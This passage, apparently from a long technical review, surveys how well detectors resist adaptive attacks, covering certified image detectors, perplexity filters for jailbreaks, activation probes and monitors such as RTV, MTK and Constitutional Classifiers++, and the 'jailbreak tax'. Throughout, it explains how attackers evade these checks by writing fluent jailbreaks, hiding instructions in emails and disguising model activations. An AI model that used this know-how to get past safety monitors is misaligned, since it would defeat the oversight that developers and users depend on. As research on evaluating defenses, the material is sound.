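*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) already describes the basic method. The defender tries to prove that no image within the limit would receive a different label, and flags the image if the proof fails. The proof always fails for an altered image that has fooled the classifier, because the original is within the limit and receives a different label. The detector therefore catches every such image, but it also flags harmless images for which the proof fails.

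Tramèr compared the best certified results he knew of. A certified classifier guaranteed 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so by the theorem's reverse direction a detector should reach 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had built a certified detector that reached 37%. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. This close agreement suggests that current detection methods gain little beyond the factor of two. Tramèr notes that the comparison is weaker evidence for certified systems, because a slow enough method can always certify more.

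Zhang and colleagues developed a certified detector from the idea behind the early sensitivity tests. They use the margin, which is the difference between a classifier's score for its chosen label and its score for the runner-up. Let *L* be a limit on how quickly the scores can change as the image changes, and measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. If an attacker makes a change of size *e* and the label flips, then

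margin of the altered image ≤ √2 · *L* · *e* − margin of the original image.

This holds because a small change can shift the scores only by a limited amount, and the attack has to use some of that shift to cancel the original label's lead before it can give the new label one. If *L* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the altered image has a margin of at most 0.71, so a defender who flags every image with a margin of 0.71 or less will catch every attack within the limit.

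An attacker who respects the limit therefore cannot avoid leaving a small margin. One problem with relying on this is that ordinary networks have no useful known bound on how quickly their scores change. If the best provable value of *L* were 100, the threshold would be 71, and the detector might flag every image. Steep changes in the scores may also explain why the early sensitivity detectors failed, since they allow a small change to the image to carry it far past the boundary.

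The other problem is that many harmless images also have small margins. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate *L* separately for each image. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors flagged every attack tested within the limit, and the mathematical guarantee covered 62–82% of these attacks. But at a limit of 0.5, one of the detectors also flagged 93.6% of harmless images. Training the network to be more robust reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. One would expect this dependence on a more robust classifier from Tramèr's theorem.

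False alarms were much rarer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where a detector caught every attack tested, with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. A²D caught 89.5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 11.2%. But the limit on the size of the change was only 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in such an image, a change of that size would alter each number by less than a tenth of one brightness step. The guarantee does not cover attackers who make larger changes.

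### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly measure the same kinds of traces as the early ones. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of an image in turn and flags the image if the network's confidence is unstable, which is another test of sensitivity. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 statistics about its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures.

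Tests of detectors have changed more than what the detectors measure, but unevenly. *FeatureLens* reports tests on familiar attacks, unfamiliar attacks and new threats such as images that jailbreak a model. These tests show whether a detector generalizes, but not whether it withstands adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both include adaptive attacks in their tests.

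In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran such attacks against four older types of detector and a new one of their own. Their detector is a second network, called a verifier, that agrees or disagrees with the classifier's label, and they trained it on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. The table shows the share of successful attacks that got past each detector at a limit of 8/255, with false alarm rates of about 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has larger images.

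| What the detector measures | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Internal activity | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Distance from typical features | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Overall strength of the output scores | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Confidence in the label | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Attackers reversed the older traces. On CIFAR-10, each of the four older detectors rated a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the altered images usually looked more normal to these detectors than ordinary images did.

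The verifier's results look believable when checked with Tramèr's method. On CIFAR-10, subtracting its missed attacks (57.2%), its false alarms (5.6%) and the classifier's ordinary errors (7.0%) from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. That implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, far below what existing classifiers achieve. The leading classifier on RobustBench, which has no detector, offers much better protection at 8/255 and labels unaltered images about as well, although it is a much larger network and took far more computing power to train.

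The verifier was also less effective against attacks that limit the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel value, a kind it had not trained on. About 95% of these attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used a trace to train the verifier, namely patterns of internal activity that distinguish real members of a class from altered images. Leaving these patterns out made the verifier less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but better at catching attacks, with 51% getting past it instead of 57%. In a separate comparison, 99.8% of attacks got past when the verifier wasn't trained on attacks. Its advantage over the older detectors therefore came almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks.

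## Filters that look for unnatural text

People could easily see that something was wrong with the first automatically generated jailbreaks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that searched for text that would make aligned models answer harmful requests. It found mostly gibberish, made up of word fragments and stray punctuation in no sensible order. Researchers soon built filters that caught nearly all of these attacks, but they miss jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

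### Why the search produced gibberish

The program selected text by how likely it made a model to comply, regardless of whether a person could read it. Such a search almost never ends on readable text, because so little of all possible text is readable. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary writing leaves about 20 plausible choices for each token, only about 10²⁶ of those strings are readable, or one in 10⁶⁴. Attackers also had no reason yet to prefer readable text.

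### How perplexity measures unnatural text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary text, the token that actually comes next usually has a fairly high probability, while in gibberish it has a very low one. Perplexity summarizes this for a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

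where *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability of one token given those before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the average negative log probability is about 3.0 and the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1/5,000, the average is about 8.5 and the perplexity is 5,000.

Averaging can hide a short run of gibberish in a long prompt. If 80 tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and 20 each have a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60. Some filters therefore compute perplexity separately for short stretches of text, called windows, and flag the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high.

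### The first filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on attacks against five small chat models. They set each threshold at the highest score in a standard collection of harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter without a jailbreak. The filters caught at least 99% of the attacks on every model. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the whole-prompt filter would raise more than 600 false alarms for every real attack. Jain and colleagues called this untenable for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defenses instead.

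In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) reduced the false alarms by considering prompt length as well as perplexity. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and nearly 90% of their 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but these were mostly very short, whereas the attacks were long. A classifier trained on both perplexity and length caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. Its published accuracy scores imply at most one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. Those prompts came largely from curated collections of questions and instructions, so the false alarm rate could be much higher for real users.

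The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test.

### Harmless text that looks unnatural

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English, especially when the prompts were short. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. That is above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas when they used perplexity alone.

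The number of false alarms also depends on which model computes the perplexity. The whole-prompt filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged 2.7% of ordinary instructions with one chat model and 11.1% of the same instructions with another.

### Detection rates on readable attacks

Attackers later developed automated methods that produce readable text without this trace, which human-written jailbreaks never had. Three more recent studies show how much the missing trace matters. Wang, Ji and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) compared 13 versions of guardrails, which are defenses that screen a model's inputs or outputs, on nine kinds of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defenses for Google's Gemini models against instructions hidden in emails. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts,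 mostly from public sources, and tested them on six models.

| Test | Kind of attack | Share flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole-prompt filter | Gibberish | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Alon and Kamfonas, with length | Gibberish | 98.9% | Below 0.01% |
| Alon and Kamfonas, with length | Human-written | 0% | Below 0.01% |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* | Gibberish | 69–75% | 1% |
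| *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* | Readable (two kinds) | 0% | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gibberish | 38% | Lowest of the 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight other kinds | 0% | Lowest of the 13 |
| Pratap and colleagues | Readable | 0% | Not measured |

Nobody had adapted the attacks to the filter in the Gemini test or in the one by Pratap and colleagues. The attacks got past it because they contained no unnatural text. Pratap and colleagues report zero detections in 3,000 checks, which is weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would provide, because the checks repeat the same 100 prompts across models and thresholds. But the prompts' perplexity was no higher than that of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most ordinary users.

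The filter that Wang and colleagues tested caught far fewer gibberish attacks than the one from 2023. In both cases, the request with the highest perplexity in a reference collection determined the threshold. But Wang and colleagues used a different collection and a different model to compute perplexity, and their low false alarm rate suggests that their threshold was high.

### Why attackers could remove the trace

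The gibberish came from the way the program searched for attacks, and jailbreaks could work without it. Human-written jailbreaks were evidence of this from the beginning. Nothing ties a jailbreak to unreadable text the way herbicide resistance is tied to slower photosynthesis in triazine-resistant weeds, where the same change causes both. Among 10²⁶ readable strings, some also make a model comply, and attackers only needed a method that looked for them.

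Perplexity doesn't seem to indicate how much less useful a jailbreak makes the model to the attacker, either. When Zhu and colleagues controlled for jailbreak length, perplexity did not help predict how much accuracy the model lost.

When attackers change their search method, traces of the old method can disappear, but any trace that the attack needs will remain. One of the Gemini defenses relies on a trace of this kind. It checks whether the action the model is about to take fits what the user asked for, without reading the email that might contain hidden instructions. If the user wanted a summary and the model tries to send an email, the check raises an alarm. Rewording the hidden instructions doesn't help the attacker, because the model still has to send the data.

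This check was the strongest defense in the Gemini tests and kept a high detection rate against adaptive attacks. But it may miss an attack that resembles the user's request, such as forwarding emails to the attacker when the user has asked the model to forward some emails. It could also flag harmless actions that seem unrelated to the request, and the tests did not measure how often this happens.

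### What natural text costs an attacker

A perplexity filter may still be useful if readable attacks are harder to write, and Jain and colleagues found early evidence that they are. When they adapted the attack to their filters, it almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. This adapted attack succeeded about as rarely as a plain harmful request. Their best variant succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its attempts passed the windowed filter. They thought text might be easier to defend than images because searching through text took much more computation, but warned that better search methods could change this.

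The need for natural text has since become less of an obstacle for attackers. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that many jailbreak methods now keep their text natural, and that perplexity filters have in effect made this a requirement for attacks. Wang and colleagues also measured how often each kind of attack worked on a small chat model with no guardrail. The gibberish attacks succeeded 13% of the time. Of the eight kinds that the perplexity filter never flagged, three succeeded more often (one 91% of the time), one equally often and four less often. The attacks also differed in other ways, including the harmful requests they used, so these figures don't measure the effect of natural text alone. But they suggest that the severe loss in the first experiments was largely due to the limitations of the search method available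 at the time.

If readable attacks still take more work to find, the extra work could discourage someone who needs a new attack for every request. It matters much less to someone who can reuse one successful attack many times, and it doesn't affect people who write jailbreaks by hand.

### Perplexity filters in 2025 and 2026

Perplexity filters now play a minor role alongside classifiers that judge the content of prompts and answers and monitors that track a model's internal activity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concluded that a perplexity filter could help alongside other defenses but was impractical alone. In its test, an automated attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 inputs. Researchers still compare new defenses with the 2023 filter, as in *SelfGrader* (2026). Some products also look for unnatural text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of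 LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes LLM-Guard, a popular security toolkit that includes a gibberish scanner.

One reason to keep such filters is their low overhead. Wang and colleagues measured almost no added delay. A language model already computes token probabilities, so a well-designed filter may need hardly any extra computation.

Classifiers that judge content catch many of the attacks that perplexity filters miss. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner, which reasons about a request before deciding whether it is harmful, performed best on average. The prompt-only version missed 28% of attacks on average, compared with 96% for the perplexity filter, and fewer than 1% of the human-written jailbreaks. A version that is also given the model's answer missed 14%. In the Gemini tests, asking the model whether its input contained hidden instructions caught 65–100%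 of the readable attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

These classifiers have problems of their own. GuardReasoner was among the slowest guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested, and one kind of attack got past every guardrail they tested at least 71% of the time. Several classifiers also raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. False alarms can be much rarer on other prompts, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four recent guardrails.

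Perplexity may be most useful against attackers who disguise a request to hide its content from a classifier. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on 1,879 harmful requests before and after encoding, translating or otherwise disguising them. The filter flagged 16% of the original requests and 29% of the disguised ones. Combining it with a content classifier could therefore help, because disguising a request to evade the classifier makes the filter more likely to flag it. The effect is weak, since 71% of the disguised requests still passed the filter. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a more specialized filter that measures the average number of characters per token. Disguised text tends to break into unusually short tokens, but a fluent jailbreak in plain English would look normal to this filter too.

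## Monitors that read a language model's internal activity

Filters for unnatural text examine only the prompt. A developer who runs the model can also examine its internal activity, which even a fluent jailbreak might make unusual. In published tests, attackers who knew how such monitors worked evaded most of them, though sometimes with worse results from their attacks. Developers still use the monitors, mainly as a low-compute first check on all traffic.

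### Activations, probes and outliers

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Patterns in these numbers can indicate what a prompt is about or whether the model is about to refuse it.

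A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*))).

Developers train the probe's weights on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

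Outlier detection works without examples of attacks. The defender records the model's activations on normal prompts and flags any prompt whose activations are too far from these. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal prompts vary. For a single value, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. If normal prompts average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt with a value of 16 has a distance of 3. For several values, it also accounts for which ones usually rise and fall together.

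### Why a jailbreak might have to leave a trace

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one pattern in the activations, called the refusal direction. Researchers can find it by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Gibberish jailbreaks worked by suppressing it. If every jailbreak had to suppress the refusal direction, attackers could not remove that trace without making the jailbreak fail.

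Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) argue more broadly in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that jailbreaks cause recognizable internal activity. In all eight open models they tested, they could reliably tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts by the models' activations. They also built a defense that scores each layer by how closely its activations resemble those of a jailbreak, then skips the layers with high scores. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, the defense stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers. A jailbreak counted as stopped if the answer was garbled or cut short.

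These jailbreaks mostly told the model to play a role or ignore its rules. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test jailbreaks produced by automated search or adapted to their defense. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, which probably made detection easier.

It is also doubtful that this trace comes from the attack disrupting refusal. Three of the eight models were base models, which are not trained to refuse, yet jailbreaks could be detected in them too. The two kinds of prompt were generally already distinguishable in the early layers. The classifiers may have recognized the way role-play prompts are written, which an attacker can change.

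### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, a detector from 2025, computes two scores from the activations for a prompt's last token. One indicates whether the model represents the request as harmful, and the other whether the activations show a change typical of jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds, because a plain harmful request should score high only on the first and the model will usually refuse it anyway. Its makers reported that no attacks succeeded in some tests on Llama-3-8B, including tests with attacks they had adapted to JBShield.

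Derya and Sunar's adaptive attacks on the same model had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations and 53.4% in the most successful one. These percentages leave out requests for which the attack found no candidate input. If those count as failures, the average is about 43%. The attacks still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time when JBShield was recalibrated with more or fewer examples.

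The jailbreak score still passed its threshold on every attack, but the harm score almost never did, and JBShield flags an attack only when both do. This doesn't show that the jailbreak score would still reveal attacks optimized to lower it, because these attacks could evade JBShield without lowering that score.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction in three layers at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless prompts and plain harmful requests each have a typical set of values. RTV flags a prompt whose Mahalanobis distance from both sets is large, on the theory that a jailbreak resembles neither. The attacks that had beaten JBShield had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. RTV caught all 164 of these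 attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 133 at a rate of 1%.

When Derya and Sunar adapted their attacks to RTV, the strongest succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacks could usually still make the model comply, but RTV flagged them. They think this is because an attack must suppress refusal to work, but a prompt must show the normal refusal pattern to pass as harmless. If they are right, the trace RTV detects is like the slow growth of the bacteria with overactive defences, which could not grow faster without losing their resistance.

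The figure of 13 times the computation mainly reflects the researchers' limit of 600 steps, because most attempts reached that limit and failed. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as the attack on JBShield. A higher limit or a better search method might raise the 7%.

Attackers can also evade RTV more easily, without adapting their prompts to it. RTV caught only 58% of one kind of fluent jailbreak, which a language model writes and refines, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar found that the activations for such prompts are close to those for harmless ones. A likely reason is that the model never represents the request as harmful, so the jailbreak has no refusal to suppress. The conflict that protects RTV would then apply only to some jailbreaking methods.

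### HiddenDetect and its replacement

HiddenDetect also measures refusal, but it derives its refusal direction from words such as "sorry" and "unable". It treats a close match between this direction and the activations at the end of a prompt as a warning sign, because the model has apparently begun to refuse, even if it goes on to answer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect and three other detectors with adaptive attacks. HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary gibberish attacks with a false alarm rate of about 5%. But it caught only 4% of adaptive attacks on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B, two small models from 2023.

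The other three detectors use different signals. SaP checks whether the activations lie within a region it has learned to classify as safe, and HSF is a small classifier that reads the last layer. GradSafe uses the changes to the model's parameters that would make a compliant answer more likely. The table also includes MTK, the replacement Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Detection rate, Llama-2-7B | Detection rate, Vicuna-7B | Jailbroken and undetected, Llama-2-7B | Jailbroken and undetected, Vicuna-7B |
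|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how similar their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten most similar harmless ones. If 40 harmful prompts are more similar than any harmless one, the best of those ten ranks is 41, so the average is high. A harmless prompt should have a low average at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to resemble harmful prompts at some layers and harmless ones at later layers. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of these averages.

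Zhang and colleagues also report that MTK caught 85% of adaptive attacks on average across 27 settings on Llama-2-7B. The average is 80% without the seven settings where the attack jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time and MTK flagged every attempt. The lowest detection rate was 29%, in a setting where the attack seldom jailbroke the model. At most 19% of attempts in any setting both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

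The reason MTK held up is less clear. An attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the rankings, so the adaptive attacks had to rely on approximations. Inputs that evade MTK may therefore exist but be hard to find. The image defenses that gave *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* its title had this problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a jailbreak's activations close to those of harmless prompts at every layer.

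False alarms would limit both replacements, because a false alarm rate of 5% is far too high where attacks are rare. Lowering the rate lets more attacks through. At 0.1%, MTK caught only 19% of gibberish attacks that had not been adapted to evade it, and HiddenDetect caught 3%.

Harmless prompts that mention crime or violence can also cause false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such prompts, HSF's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 32%. HiddenDetect's rose only to 6%, and MTK's was 2%, but MTK had an advantage because its reference prompts included 200 from the same collection as the test prompts.

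### How far to trust the replacements

In both papers, the researchers who proposed the new detector also ran the adaptive attacks on it. They had more reason to try hard against the older detectors than against their own. The failures of JBShield and HiddenDetect are still convincing, but the evidence for RTV and MTK will remain weaker until outsiders attack them. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks, so it doesn't help in judging whether the RTV and MTK results are plausible.

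The models are also small and old. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama-3-8B, and RTV would need new layers and calibration for another model. Larger models may represent refusal differently, which could help either side. The attackers in these tests had full access to the model and the detector. Users of a commercial chatbot don't have this access, so they should find it harder to evade a monitor.

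Adaptive attacks also defeated most of the 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### The obfuscation tax

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found more generally that a model can behave harmfully while its activations look harmless. Their attacks reduced the detection rate of probes trained to recognize harmfulness from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. Outlier detectors were vulnerable too. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others, but they did not eliminate the problem.

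Bailey and colleagues also found that evading the monitors could make the model less useful, a loss they call the obfuscation tax. The model performed worse at writing SQL database queries when its activations also had to get past a monitor. Unlike the jailbreak tax, this loss arises only when the attacker has to evade a monitor.

A monitor can therefore be worth running even if skilled attackers can evade it, because evading it may get them worse answers. Similarly, in some resistant bacteria and mosquitoes, a change that repaired one harmful side effect of resistance caused another.

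How much protection the tax gives depends on what the attacker wants. The model computes its answer from its activations, so disguising them may damage information it needs. A complicated task probably leaves less room for disguise than a simple one. The tax would then matter most to someone who needs long, correct technical work from the model, and very little to someone who wants a short answer. The 90% success rate shows the tax does not stop models from complying with harmful requests.

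It is uncertain whether the tax will last. Attackers initially lost most of their success when they made text look natural, but this loss shrank as search methods improved, and the same could happen here. The tax is more likely to persist if the monitor reads activations that the model needs to do the harmful task. An attacker would then be like the canola breeders, who could not separate triazine tolerance from slower photosynthesis. Nobody has yet shown that such activations exist for a harmful task, and a result on SQL queries is only a first indication.

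### Probes in Google's Gemini

The probes that developers use in products mostly detect harmful content rather than signs of a jailbreak. This is sensible because a jailbreak has to make the model deal with a harmful request, whatever other side effects the attacker removes. But results from Bailey and colleagues show that harmful content can produce different activations from those in the probe's training examples.

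*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The table compares the team's chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team asked to classify the same prompts.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
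|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain harmful requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
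| Harmful requests reworded by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed the known jailbreaks less often than the plain prompts, although both contained the same kind of harmful requests, so the jailbreaks apparently left an additional trace. The reworded requests were much harder to catch, even though they were not reworded in response to the probe's decisions. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

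Long prompts were a problem even without an adaptive attacker. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. The chosen probe instead scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score, much as the windowed perplexity filter does. Using the highest score can easily cause too many false alarms, since a long prompt contains many stretches that a probe could score wrongly. Another design, which used the highest score for any single token, flagged 82% of ordinary very long prompts.

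The probe's main advantage is its running cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts in one version, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

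Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ has a similar design. It is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer, and the scores are smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't cause an alarm. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, built from a small language model, also checks the exchange. The final decision gives roughly equal weight to the probe and the second classifier.

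Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% (see section 1). According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The probe also did well by itself on recorded attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded. It made different mistakes from the second classifier, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. An attacker who can adapt to both might still find inputs that evade both.

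Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the complete system, making 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack worked on all eight. The previous generation had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 in the new system, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

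These testers could adjust their attacks after failures, so their results are better evidence about adaptive attacks than a test on recorded jailbreaks. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked on all eight questions against an earlier two-stage version without a probe, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. This is compatible with the failures Bailey and colleagues found, because their attackers could use information from inside the model. Anthropic's users see only text and can't easily tell whether changing a prompt has made the model's activations look less suspicious. The protection therefore depends partly on secrecy. If someone stole the model's parameters, or if a developer used the same kind of probe on a model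 that anyone can download, attackers could search directly for inputs that disguise the activations.

According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic still uses this design in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which has a probe and a second classifier to guard against cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards still raise false alarms. Anthropic reported fewer of them for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with stronger cyber capabilities, than for Fable 5 at launch, but it chose a wide safety margin and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

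## The loss of ability in jailbroken models

Jailbreaking a model can make it less accurate, a loss called the jailbreak tax. This loss makes a jailbreak less useful to attackers even if the developer runs no detector. In early tests, some jailbreaks removed most of a model's accuracy. Newer models lose much less, and one strong attack barely reduces their accuracy.

### How to measure the jailbreak tax

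Researchers express the tax as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, normally solves 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. A jailbreak with a tax of 91% leaves it solving about 8.5%.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. Its tax therefore measures how good the answers are but not how often the jailbreak works, although an attacker cares about both. Suppose a model's normal accuracy is 94%, and a jailbreak gets it to answer half of the questions, with 80% of those answers correct. The tax is only about 15%, but the attacker gets correct answers to 40% of the questions.

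The test format also limits how high the tax can go. A model that has lost all its ability can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B normally scores 79.2% on one such biology test, so guessing every answer would give a tax of about 68%. Guessing hardly helps with maths problems that need a numerical answer, so a 91% tax in maths and a 60% tax in biology could reflect equally severe damage.

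### The first signs of a tax

Many researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful if the model did not refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that this measure made many jailbreaks look more useful than they were. When they tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

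They then tested 37 jailbreaks in two situations where refusal would not affect the results. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave these to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. Both times, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

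In the first test, a language model graded the answers by how specific and convincing they were, but a convincing answer can be wrong. The exam questions had known answers, but there were only 171 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points between two jailbreaks could be due to chance.

### Making models refuse harmless questions

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Outside researchers also rarely have an unrestricted version of a commercial model to compare with the jailbroken one. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

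The researchers instructed some Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded maths problems to sound harmful, for instance by asking about bombs instead of apples. Because the rewording alone might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other unusual but harmless things, and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline.

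The eight attacks tested had taxes ranging from near zero to 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy. An attack's success rate gave little indication of its tax, since attacks that succeeded about equally often could have very different taxes. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similarly high taxes under most attacks.

The attack that most damaged performance in maths was one that Souly and colleagues had singled out as effective. It uses another language model to reword the request, which may do little harm to a general request but ruin a maths problem, where the answer depends on every number. The two papers also graded answers differently, with Souly and colleagues rewarding convincing answers and Nikolić and colleagues rewarding correct ones.

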